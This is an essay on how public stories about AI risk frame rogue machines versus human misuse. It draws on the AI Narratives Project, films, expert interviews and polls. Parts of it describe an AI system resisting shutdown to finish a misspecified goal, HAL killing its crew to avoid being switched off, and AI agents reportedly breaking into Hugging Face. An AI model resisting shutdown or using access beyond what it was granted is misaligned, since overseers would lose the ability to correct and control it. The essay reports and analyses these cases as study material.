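# Rogue machines or human misuse: which dangers public stories about AI should stress, and what the choice means for policy

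## The two stories and what is in dispute

Public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) draws mainly on two stories. In the first, AI systems come to act against people, who lose the ability to stop them. In the second, AI systems do what their users want, and some users want to do harm. Novelists, film-makers, journalists, scientists and the companies that build AI tell both stories. People who want AI to go well disagree about which one the public most needs to hear. They disagree partly about the machines, but more about how a frightening story affects its audience's opinions, the work of engineers and the laws that parliaments pass.

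*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard form of the takeover story among researchers. Someone gives a very capable system a goal but leaves out something that matters, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. A system can reach nearly any goal more easily if it keeps running and has plenty of resources, so staying switched on is useful to it. When its operators notice the mistake and try to shut it down, it resists. If it has by then improved its own abilities far beyond theirs, it can foresee what they will try next. Neither the people nor the machine in this story are malicious, but the story does assume that systems with general abilities at or above the human level will one day exist.

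A real case illustrates the misuse story. In 2022, as Swoboda and colleagues recount, Urbina and co-workers took an AI system for designing medicines and showed how easily it could propose thousands of possible chemical warfare agents instead, some of them potentially deadlier than known weapons. The software had no aims of its own and did not escape human control. A proposed molecule is still some way from a weapon, and it is hard to judge how far material obstacles hold back people who want one, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare for governments.

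### Three dangers behind the contrast

Human misuse of AI includes potential catastrophes as well as ordinary crime, though contrasting it with rogue machines obscures this. Swoboda and colleagues count accidents and misuse, especially those involving biological and chemical weapons, as one of the two main routes by which AI might lead to human extinction. The "people" side of the contrast also combines deliberate harm, such as using AI to make a weapon or seize power, with harm that is usually unintended, such as an employer's software marking down women's applications.

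| Danger | What goes wrong | Does anyone intend harm? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | AI systems pursue goals of their own and people cannot stop them | Not necessarily | A system resists shutdown in order to finish a badly specified task |
| Misuse | People use AI to harm others | Yes | Fraud, weapons, the seizure of power |
| Present harms | AI already in use does damage | Often not | Biased decisions, loss of privacy, misinformation |

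Official documents divide the subject differently. Bengio and colleagues use three categories: malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic" risks such as job losses. They class loss of control as a malfunction, along with fabricated facts and faulty code. The 2025 edition of their report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition leaves these present harms to other assessments and concentrates on risks from the most capable systems.

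The two dangers can also overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control. Some scholars doubt that the machine should ever be the focus of the story. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises the argument of Johnson and Verdicchio, who count human actors as part of any AI system and warn that debates about risk can mistake the autonomy of people for the autonomy of machines. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) makes the related argument that dramatic "human versus machine" contrasts obscure questions of power. These accounts fairly describe AI as companies and governments use it today, but they do not refute the takeover story, which concerns the case where no person is in control any longer.

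### Four terms

The Royal Society's 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* uses the literary theorist Mieke Bal's definition of a narrative as an "ensemble of texts, images, spectacles, events and cultural artefacts" that tells a story. The report came out of the AI Narratives Project, which the Society, Britain's academy of sciences, ran with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge. For AI, a narrative is a recurring story about what the technology is and where it leads, and it can appear in a company's statement about safety as well as in a film.

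Framing means presenting a matter so that one cause, one culprit and one kind of remedy stand out. In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the company Hugging Face while working for their developer, OpenAI. One could describe this as machines going rogue. Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn’t That Dangerous*, a personal newsletter, says that somebody failed to watch the machines. The first description points towards better technical control, the second towards supervision of companies.

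Loss of control is the policy term for AI systems acting outside human direction, but definitions vary widely. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They also distinguish an active form, in which systems undermine oversight, from a passive one, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without any machine gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, so a chatbot that gets round one of its built-in restrictions technically qualifies. A headline about "loss of control" may therefore refer to anything from a chatbot giving a forbidden answer to the extreme case, an AI takeover that ends human government.

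The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential risk" broadly, to cover human extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or a dystopia with no way out. Swoboda and colleagues narrow the term to extinction because most of the public argument is about that. The broad sense is better for comparing the two stories because it includes human-made risks such as a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent.

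### From Frankenstein to Terminator

People told the takeover story long before anyone could build a computer. The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is flesh, not machinery, but Victor Frankenstein refuses to make it a mate for fear that "a race of devils" would endanger the human species. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", artificial servants revolt and slaughter most of humanity. Isaac Asimov later named the pattern the "Frankenstein complex". Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) comes closest to the researchers' version. The ship's computer, HAL 9000, decides that the crew's willingness to switch it off threatens the mission, and kills most of them. The *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, are further from it because their military computer turns murderous as soon as it becomes self-aware, whereas the physicist Stephen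 Hawking, who took the danger seriously, thought the real risk was a machine's competence, not its malice.

An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, described in the Royal Society report, identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring motif in films about AI. The killer robot, however, is much more typical of Western stories. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society's announcement of that report, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, the friendly robot cat of Japanese fiction.

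In other fiction, people are the danger, or at least the machine has no will of its own. *Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) mentions Steven Soderbergh's film *Kimi* (2022), a thriller about voice assistants and surveillance, and many episodes of the television series *Black Mirror*. People are often partly to blame in takeover plots as well. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), two computers seize control of the world after the American and Soviet governments put them in charge of defence.

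### Strong and weak AI narratives

Bory and colleagues build on a distinction that the philosopher John Searle drew in 1980. Strong AI would reproduce all the intellectual functions of a human being, while weak AI handles a specific task, such as chess or translation. Strong AI narratives credit machines with human or superhuman faculties, and weak AI narratives are about how narrow systems work and what effects they have. "Weak" describes the system in the story, and Bory and colleagues think weak AI narratives may well influence users more than strong ones do.

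Strong and weak AI narratives both appear in fiction and in the news. The film *Kimi* is a weak AI narrative. A strong one reached the news in 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the press he believed that LaMDA, a language model he was testing, was sentient. Google denied it and fired him. Bory and colleagues see another strong AI narrative in the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. The non-profit asked developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, and raised the prospect of "nonhuman minds" that might replace us. Bory and colleagues find that policy documents tend to mix the two kinds. A draft report from a European Parliament committee floated the idea of AI as a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire, while the European Union's AI Act of 2024 deals with more practical matters, including biometrics, education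 and border control.

They prefer weak AI narratives because they fear that strong ones will draw political attention away from concrete harms. They support this with examples but no measurements. The AI Act is an awkward example for them because, by their own account, the grand talk came first and the rules still dealt with concrete uses. The distinction is also slightly dated, since they describe every existing system as specific to one domain, which fits poorly with the general-purpose systems that Bengio and colleagues assess.

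The distinction between strong and weak AI narratives also differs from the one between rogue machines and human misuse. The drug-design case is a weak AI narrative that could end in mass death. A story about a tyrant with an obedient superintelligence would be a strong AI narrative about human misuse.

### How large a danger is, and whether to talk about it

This debate mixes the question of which danger is larger with the question of which is more useful to talk about. In an April 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and added that putting all the focus on it draws attention away from more important things. Her first remark is about how likely the danger is and her second is about the effect of discussing it, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.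 AI takeover could be the gravest danger even if films about it did only harm. If takeover is unlikely, talking about it might still persuade legislators to pass safety laws that help against misuse.

Experts still disagree widely on the first question. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. They judge that current systems could not cause a loss of control, but their evidence dates from before December 2025, which is old for this field.

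The dispute intensified in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Franzen (2026) addressed the first question in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, replying that he worries more about humans who use AI to oppress and kill other humans. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* addressed the second, arguing that the real objection to such warnings concerns their framing, not the probabilities. *Why They Disagree* (2025) records another common reply, that a century of robot fiction has taught people to expect a robot takeover. That may be true, but it would explain only where the fear came from and would not answer either question.

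The second question turns on cause and effect. The premise of the AI Narratives Project, as CFI's *AI Narratives* puts it, is that talk about new technologies "can significantly influence their development, regulation, and place in public opinion". That breaks up into at least seven narrower claims, some of which could be true while others are false:

- Stories change what people believe about AI.
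- Fear of one danger crowds out concern about others. The best-known version, that talk of existential risk reduces attention to present harms, is the distraction hypothesis, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls contested. It could fail for individuals and still hold for agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials and the press treat as pressing.
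- Warnings prompt precaution. A prediction that fails because people heard it and acted is a self-defeating prophecy, and a successful warning is one of these.
- Warnings backfire. People may feel fear without efficacy, the belief that a remedy exists and that they can help to bring it about.
- Stories influence the people who build AI, and perhaps the models as well, since these learn from text that includes such stories. The risk here is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because people or models acted on it.
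- Stories assign blame, to the machine or to whoever made and used it.
- Stories steer law towards some remedies and away from others.

Someone who thinks AI takeover is the worst danger has good reason to publicise it if warnings lead to precautions, but to keep quiet if they mostly encourage developers to build AI faster. Someone concerned mainly about present harms can accept a good deal of talk about takeover, provided that it doesn't reduce public concern about those harms.

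### The camps

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) distinguishes three groups and represents each with one manifesto-like text. Existential-risk proponents, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warn that a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours could wipe out humanity, and they want a halt or strict international limits. Accelerationists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect technology to solve humanity's material problems and see regulation as the threat. Critical AI scholars, such as those at the Distributed AI Research Institute, prioritise the harms that marginalised communities already suffer.

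That scheme has no separate category for the misuse camp, which includes Franzen and mainly fears what people will do with powerful AI. Gyges holds a related view, that the companies are the dangerous party. Others decline to choose. *Method, Mind, and Morality* reports that one study of AI news included "balanced risks" among its proposed narratives, alongside existential risk, accelerationism and immediate societal risks.

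## What the AI Narratives Project found and advised

The Leverhulme Centre and the Royal Society ran the AI Narratives Project together. It grew out of questions raised in the Society's public dialogue on machine learning. *From Homer to HAL*, a University of Cambridge article announcing the project's report, describes it as the first large-scale study of how popular culture portrays AI and what effect this has.

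Four workshops in Cambridge and London, between May 2017 and May 2018, brought together more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. The first workshop covered the history of stories about intelligent machines, and the second covered earlier arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and climate change. The third compared popular myths with the actual technology. At the fourth, journalists, artists and science communicators discussed what they might do differently.

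The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists seven authors for the resulting report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. They include Stephen Cave, the Centre's director; Claire Craig, then the Royal Society's chief science policy officer; and the researchers Sarah Dillon and Kanta Dihal. The report appeared on 11 December 2018, when the Royal Society announced it as "published today", although its last page gives November 2018 as the date of issue. The date in the Cambridge article, 11 December 2019, must be a slip, because the article places the October 2017 release of *Blade Runner 2049* in "last autumn" and the report refers to the 2019 *Terminator* film as still to come.

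The project's report summarises what people said at the workshops, and the team did not claim to have reviewed the research systematically. It covers only the English-speaking West, mainly Britain.

### Human bodies and extreme outcomes

The team found that in the best-known stories, AI has a human-like body and the outcome is extreme, either wonderful or terrible. The Royal Society report offers several explanations for the human-like bodies. People think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings in their own image. They also imagine machines doing human jobs. In Homer's *Iliad*, the oldest known story of something like AI, the god Hephaestus makes golden attendants to do the work of servants. Human-like AI is also practical for film and television, which need actors.

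Some well-known fiction depicts intelligent machines without humanlike bodies. In E.M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, people depend on a vast system, and even worship it, until it breaks down. This is close to what policy documents now call passive loss of control. Such stories better match the technology at the time of the project, much of which worked out of sight inside other systems. The Royal Society (2017) gave as examples software that helps doctors detect breast cancer and emergency services respond faster to floods.

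The report matches each of four extreme hopes for AI with a corresponding fear. People hope that AI will give them much longer lives, but fear losing their humanity. They hope for freedom from work, but fear becoming obsolete. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, including for company, but fear growing apart from one another. They hope for powerful new means of defence, but fear that the machines will enslave or destroy them.

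This scheme leaves out human misuse, in which one group of people uses AI against another. All four fears are about what machines do to people or what people become when they live with machines. The team took the fears from the dominant stories, so the omission may reflect those stories more than the team's own view. Still, the problems the team wants discussed more are mostly present harms, and the report doesn't argue for misuse stories.

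### Why disaster makes a better film

Films are expensive, so studios prefer to finance ones that resemble earlier successes. The report quotes the director Lana Wachowski's complaint that "originality cannot be economically modelled". On this account, the *Terminator* series has shaped the public's picture of AI since 1984 partly because each film made the next easier to finance. The same habit could help an unusual film, since one success gives studios a new model to copy. The report also expresses hope that services such as Netflix will give small productions a larger audience.

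News organisations face a similar problem. They need clicks and advertising, and they work fast, so they use pictures that readers already know. In Britain, many of them illustrated articles about AI safety with pictures of the Terminator.

Stories also depend on conflict, and a perfect world is dull to read about. This explains the preference for dystopia, but not for rogue machines in particular. Many thrillers get just as much conflict from a tyrant or a crooked company, so the economic explanation is still needed to account for the preference for rogue robots.

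### "False fears"

The team objected to exaggerated hope as well as exaggerated fear. Utopian stories create expectations that the technology cannot meet, and the public may then lose confidence in both the technology and the people who promoted it. Debate could also be misdirected by what the report calls "false fears". Stories about implausible robots may draw attention away from present harms, which are harder to turn into a gripping story. In debates about jobs, people may picture only robots replacing workers and ignore new forms of business. Frightened people may also reject technology that would help them.

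Exaggerated stories about AI could lead to bad regulation if policymakers or voters believe them. Exaggerated hope might lead a government to leave an industry alone while it grows in ways that conflict with social values. Exaggerated fear might lead to rules that stifle innovation, or take up officials' time on something that needs no rules. Research money might also go to whichever field the stories have made famous.

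These are reasonable conjectures, but the report does not name an AI law that a story made worse. Dihal offered one small piece of evidence, telling the University of Cambridge that a 100-page US Navy report had referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Asimov invented the laws as a storytelling device, and Dihal pointed out that there would be no story if they worked perfectly. The reference is a little alarming, but it does not show that a story led to a bad regulation.

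The argument also depends heavily on the word "false". Time spent on a well-founded fear isn't wasted, even if a silly film first made it popular. The argument therefore assumes that takeover is unlikely or very distant.

When the Royal Society announced the report, it said that AI needs more varied portrayals "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". That goal raises another worry, because someone who wants the public to be confident has a reason to dislike frightening stories whether or not they are true. The report itself puts more weight on well-founded debate, and it rejects any attempt to control public narratives as "neither achievable nor desirable".

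### Lessons from nuclear power, GM crops and climate change

At the second workshop, scientists and others described three earlier controversies they had been through. The case studies in the Royal Society report are therefore participants' recollections, and they concern public promises, warnings and images more than fiction.

Hopes and fears about nuclear power were both extreme. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the American atomic energy agency, promised electricity "too cheap to meter". Progress was slower than such talk suggested, and the disappointment affected policy and investment. Decades later, people were still citing his promise as an example of hype. The mushroom clouds over Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave the public a lasting image of destruction. Some participants thought this fear had done some good by encouraging researchers and engineers to make safety part of their working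 culture. The report likewise says that stories of extreme fear can help people consider safety early in research, regulation and use.

This is a significant concession from a project that worried about the Terminator. But the nuclear case is only partly comparable to AI takeover, because the mushroom cloud was a picture of something that had happened, and real accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima kept safety in people's minds afterwards. The case is good evidence that fear can be useful when disasters back it up, but weaker evidence that a fictional disaster would have the same effect.

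The dispute over GM crops was largely about people. Supporters promised food for the hungry, including rice with added vitamin A. Opponents asked who was developing the crops and who would profit, and the argument became tied to globalisation, corporate control and the legacy of colonialism. The report calls GM a "lightning rod" for these wider concerns and warns that they can draw debate away from a technology's actual risks and benefits. It identifies the same concern in the widespread fear that a few powerful companies or countries will control AI.

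By the report's own reasoning, then, the GM crops case shows that stories about greedy companies can distract people, just as stories about machines can. A critic of those companies would reply that corporate control was one of the actual risks, not a separate issue that got mixed up with the science. That reply has some force, especially for AI, where the owner of a system largely decides what it is for. But it means that whether a story counts as a distraction depends on what one already believes the real danger to be.

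Climate change shows how a framing can favour particular remedies. People who see it as a problem of technology look to inventions such as geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), while those who see an environmental problem want changes in politics, the economy and behaviour. Wording also caused trouble, since a phrase such as "low confidence" means different things to scientists and newspaper readers. Because the worst effects seemed decades away, some people felt powerless or lost interest. The report recommends clear models that show the uncertainties, several possible futures and what different actions would achieve. Showing what actions would achieve addresses efficacy, because it gives people a reason to take them.

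### What the team recommended

The team wanted communicators to be honest about uncertainty and to find stories that excite people without adding to hype. It suggested new images, such as an ant colony or a business, to depict intelligence that is not confined to a single body, and more stories about ordinary uses of AI. It also wanted a wider range of people to tell stories about AI. Stock pictures tend to show AI as a white plastic man, and films often make female robots into objects of desire. The report suggests that the fear of domination by a cleverer machine may reflect a history in which some groups justified ruling others by claiming to be more intelligent.

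Its other main suggestion was to bring researchers and the public together to talk. Britain had already tried this through the Royal Society's dialogue on machine learning and citizens' juries run by the RSA, a separate charity. The results were rather reassuring. People judged AI application by application, asking what each was for, who would benefit and whether it was necessary. They asked these questions about human purposes even though they had grown up with the *Terminator* films like everyone else. However, most people form their opinions about AI without a guided discussion with scientists.

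The project's influence is hard to establish. CFI says it alerted policymakers and industry to the importance of narratives, and names Boeing and UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, among its collaborators. In ITU's 2018 slides, *Global AI Narratives*, Craig and Dihal quote a House of Lords committee that praised the Centre as an excellent example of collaboration between disciplines. None of this shows whether any story or law changed as a result.

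### Decades or centuries

According to the report, popular stories focus on a very small part of AI research, or on things "decades if not centuries away from becoming a technological reality". The report also said that human-like AI might never be possible.

Nobody can yet show that this was wrong, because people disagree about what would count as human-like. But it has proved a poor guide to what deserved attention. Within eight years, companies had built systems that could hold a conversation on almost any subject, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Officials who had postponed the question of control for a few decades would have been unprepared. The complaint about bodies has held up much better, since the agents were software and had no humanoid bodies like the Terminator's.

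The team's later work has concentrated on the stories themselves and how to study them. Cave, Dihal and Dillon edited a history, *AI Narratives* (2020), and Cave and Dihal wrote the paper *The Whiteness of AI* (2020). Cave and Dihal also worked on *Scary Robots*, a 2019 survey of what the British public believes about AI. The Centre's Global AI Narratives project extended the research beyond the English-speaking West, and its output includes a report on the Middle East and North Africa. In *Storylistening* (2021), Dillon and Craig discussed using stories as evidence. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) summarises them as proposing that policymakers take an active interest in the stories people tell, as a form of public participation.

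### The experts' missing stories

In the summer of 2020, Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 academics, from computer scientists to scholars of literature, about which stories about AI dominate and which are missing. The interviewees thought that good news about AI was usually either too optimistic or close to magic. They thought bad news was either spectacular, with machines surpassing and replacing humanity, or a personal threat to the listener's job or safety. One interviewee spoke of a "story crisis". Chubb and colleagues put the phrase in their title, but concede that "crisis" may be the wrong word for something that seems permanent.

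Nearly all the interviewees considered superintelligence a matter for fiction, though they differed over how likely it was. They agreed that the subject distracted from AI's opportunities and from critical voices. A social scientist predicted that the future of AI would be "more like Google than like The Terminator". One scientist went further and dismissed the threats to jobs and to humanity as "absolute nonsense", arguing that AI systems were inflexible and could do only narrowly defined tasks. That argument was soon outdated, because three months after the paper appeared in August 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could do many kinds of tasks.

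The stories that interviewees felt were missing were mostly modest and often cheerful. Interviewees mentioned AI in farming, factories and the post, where it makes small improvements that nobody notices. More than half wanted stories about art and creativity, and others suggested health care, the environment or social justice. Several admitted that such stories might be boring. A person's circumstances also affect which stories appeal to them. One interviewee with very poor eyesight was eager for self-driving cars, but their partner hated the idea.

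Stories about human wrongdoing, as a group, were not on the list of missing stories. The interviewees thought that surveillance and privacy were already at the front of people's minds, and mentioned documentaries about Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data. If they were right, the public in 2020 already had a well-known story about people and companies misusing AI, as well as the Terminator story.

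The interviews cannot show whether the interviewees were right. Chubb and colleagues say they studied what experts believe about stories, not the stories themselves or their audiences. Yet in their summary they go further and say that dominant narratives "distract and mislead" the public. Twenty-five academics thought so, but none of them had measured this effect for the study.

### Untold AI

Christopher Noessel, who writes about the technology in science fiction, compared screen stories with expert advice. He began at a retreat in Norway, where he ran a workshop also called "AI Narratives" but unconnected with the Cambridge project. In *What AI Stories Aren’t We Telling (That We Should Be)?* he lists more than 100 films and television shows that feature AI. For each, he noted what a viewer might reasonably conclude about real AI, such as that it will be evil. He then reduced a collection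 of manifestos about AI to a list of instructions, a step he describes in *Untold AI* (2018), and matched the two lists to see what was left over.

In *Untold AI video*, a page that collects his series, Noessel reports 22 instructions that appeared on screen and 27 that did not, a number he later raised to 29. Films often show a machine whose goals conflict with human welfare, and quite a few show villains using AI, but they cover prevention much less. Noessel found nothing about keeping AI secure from criminals, a person's right to have a human review a machine's decision, or liability law. He attributed this partly to the medium, since careful design is slow and tedious to watch. Audiences also know too little about AI to object to nonsense, so producers have no reason to avoid it.

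Some lessons from films matched no expert concern. The worst, according to *Untold AI*, is that AI will learn to value life because people are lovable, as in the film *Chappie*. Researchers expect that somebody will have to design good goals into a system from the start. The Royal Society worried about stories that raise false fears, but this lesson is falsely reassuring, and a viewer who believed it might think safety research unnecessary.

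Noessel also ranked the films and shows by how closely they followed the experts. He gave one point for each lesson that matched an instruction, subtracted five for each myth, and multiplied the total by the critics' rating. *Person of Interest*, a television series in which a small team uses a carefully restricted superintelligence to prevent crimes and struggles against an unrestricted one that the government uses, came first. *Alien*, whose villains include a company that sacrifices its crew, came second, and *Colossus: The Forbin Project* third. The Cambridge project treated *The Terminator* as the emblem of misleading fiction, but the film made Noessel's top ten because it shows why people need an off switch and why a machine's goals must include human welfare.

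That result deserves some caution, because in *Untold AI* Noessel calls his tagging of the films more a craft than a science. He took his list of myths from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, and this may have favoured films about powerful machines. He also added a manifesto he had helped to write, and it had more connections to the films than any other. He disclosed all this, but someone else might well have produced a different ranking from the same films.

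### Writing different stories on purpose

Others have tried to commission the missing stories. Levent (2025), in *Stories for the Future 2024*, describes a day and a half at Stanford University in which 11 film-makers and AI researchers worked in pairs to turn a research paper into a scene. Every scene had to include AI, but none could be about whether an AI is a person or about AI as a threat, the two plots that writers tend to try first. The restriction is a useful exercise for writers, but as general advice it would also discourage honest stories about danger.

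The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI training in 2023, has also paid for hopeful fiction. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its work on futures, recalls that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". According to Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, the institute ran a contest in which teams imagined friendly futures with AI, and was preparing a free course on this kind of "worldbuilding". Javorsky argues that people cannot reduce risks or steer towards good futures they have not imagined. The institute evidently thinks the public needs both warnings and hope.

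It also supported a competition for television scripts about fair uses of AI. The winning entry is set in a town where AI serves every resident equally, until the first murder in a generation upsets everyone. The writer still needed something to go wrong, which is consistent with the Royal Society's report, but the AI did not have to be the cause.

Others have since made similar appeals. After a 2023 summit, the British arts charity Cheltenham Festivals and the University of Bristol produced a report that called for better debate about AI and criticised narrow understandings of it. Schneier on Security's *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* calls on scientists and engineers to push the technology in a beneficial direction, while conceding that AI seems to be making many things worse.

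These efforts assume that better fiction would improve public reasoning about AI. Dillon told the University of Cambridge that science fiction offers a large stock of thought experiments, which people should treat as "an important dataset". Walton (2024) is more sceptical in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, and asks readers to imagine that massacres take place near their homes every day and that storytellers respond by inviting sympathy for the murderers' weapons. If that comparison is fair, replacing the Terminator with a friendlier robot would not help much, because the audience would still be looking at the weapon rather than the people using it.

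## How films and headlines change what people believe about AI

The AI Narratives Project started from the premise that stories affect what the public believes about AI. Psychology gives good reasons to expect this, but most of the evidence consists of polls, which show only how many people fear AI. Finding out what made them afraid is much harder.

### From story to belief

People tend to find a statement more believable once they have heard it several times, even if they have no new reason to believe it. Somebody who has watched machines revolt in a dozen films may come to find the idea familiar, and then plausible. People also judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s. Most people can picture the Terminator more easily than a piece of hiring software, so they may overestimate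 the danger from robots. Framing can change what people think about an event, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, without changing the facts.

Each of these effects needs its own experiment. To test repetition, researchers can show one group a claim several times and another group only once, then ask both how true it is. To test vividness, they can present the same risk to one group as a dramatic scene and to another as a dry summary, then ask both how likely it is. To test framing, they can describe the same events in different words. In all three cases they must assign people to groups at random, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else. Hoes and Gilardi used random assignment with headlines about AI to test the distraction hypothesis. Researchers should also ask people again some weeks later, since a film may frighten them for an evening without changing what they believe.

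A survey that finds more fear among film fans cannot show that the films caused it. People who already distrust technology may choose such films or remember them better. An interest in computers might also lead someone both to watch science fiction and to worry about AI. The same problem arises when surveys link fear to knowledge of AI. In a late 2024 survey reported by MarketingProfs, 36% of American adults were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Learning about AI may have worried them, or they may have read about it because they were worried.

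In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied films and attitudes to autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human decision. Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines tended to be more opposed to such weapons, but this is only a correlation. Young and Carpenter also ran an experiment in which they reminded some people of popular culture before asking for their views. The reminder strengthened the link among those who knew the films best, which suggests that a remembered film can affect an answer when something brings it to mind. The experiment did not measure the effect of seeing the films for the first time. Opposing autonomous weapons is also different from expecting an AI takeover, since people can object to a weapon because of what a government would do with it.

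### British opinion before ChatGPT

For *Scary Robots*, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed 1,078 people from an online panel and weighted the answers to represent the British population. Only the 85% who had heard of AI answered the remaining questions. They saw, in random order, eight statements based on the four hopes and four fears that the Cambridge team had found in popular stories. For each, they said whether they had heard it before, how they felt about it and whether they expected it to come true.

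| Statement | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope: computers do more everyday tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Hope: smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Hope: medicine advances so far that we could live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Hope: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Fear: we rely too much on machines, which replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
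| Fear: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Fear: we prefer the company of AI to that of people | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Fear: we enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Only two of the four hopes excited more people than they worried. Even the idea of AI as a perfect friend made people uneasy. The takeover story was well known, but the story about machines replacing people was better known and worried slightly more people. The takeover statement was mildly worded. Computers could become "more powerful than us" without rebelling or killing anyone, so the result does not mean that 30% of the British public expected a robot uprising.

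The four statements that most people had heard were also the four that most people thought likely. Repetition may make a story believable, or journalists may write more about things that are likely to happen; the survey results are consistent with both explanations. Familiarity was less clearly related to fear. Only 20% had heard that people might come to prefer AI's company, yet this worried as many people as the well-known story about replacement.

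Cave, Coughlan and Dihal also asked people to describe AI to a friend in their own words. A quarter of the 622 answers mentioned robots, which fits the Royal Society's complaint about human-like bodies on screen. Only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. The researchers say that this is too few to support any conclusion, and people can forget where an idea came from. They were more surprised that 47% of people with higher incomes and more education had heard that computers might become more powerful than us, compared with 39% of other people. They had expected a smaller gap between the classes, or one in the other direction, because British tabloids so often illustrate news about AI with the Terminator.

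About 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. One person asked, "Who is going to ask me?" Some blamed companies or politicians, and others thought technology would advance whatever anyone did.

### Why the polls seem to disagree

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, pollsters began asking whether AI might end humanity. Their results vary so much that a writer could use them to support very different claims about public opinion.

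In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought people were likely to lose the ability to control it. In September 2026, Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico, and 63% said the risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity was at least moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes this group as believing there is at least a "moderate" chance that AI could do so.

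The rise from 53% in the YouGov poll to 63% in the Politico poll eleven months later does not show that more Americans expect disaster, because a risk can be serious without being likely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10%. Someone who put the chance at 15% could honestly have told YouGov that the outcome was unlikely and told Public First, in the Politico poll, that the risk was significant. The 63% consists of 17% who called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. Without the "moderate" group the figure is 37%, and fear seems to have fallen sharply since 2025, so the direction of the apparent change depends on whether that group is counted.

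People can agree even more easily that AI has the *potential* to end humanity, since they can believe this while being nearly sure that it won't. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That wording covers a threat that is only possible and might never be carried out, and respondents gave their level of concern rather than an estimate of the likelihood.

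Two questions that both use the word "likely" can also give very different results. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). About twice that share told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. "Destroy" may sound less final than "go extinct", since people might survive the destruction of their civilisation. The polls also covered slightly different groups, registered voters in one and all adults in the other.

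An October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked about several AI risks. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of respondents saw a high risk of human extinction.

| Poll of Americans | Date | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
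| *The Argument* | May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to cause extinction | 27% likely |
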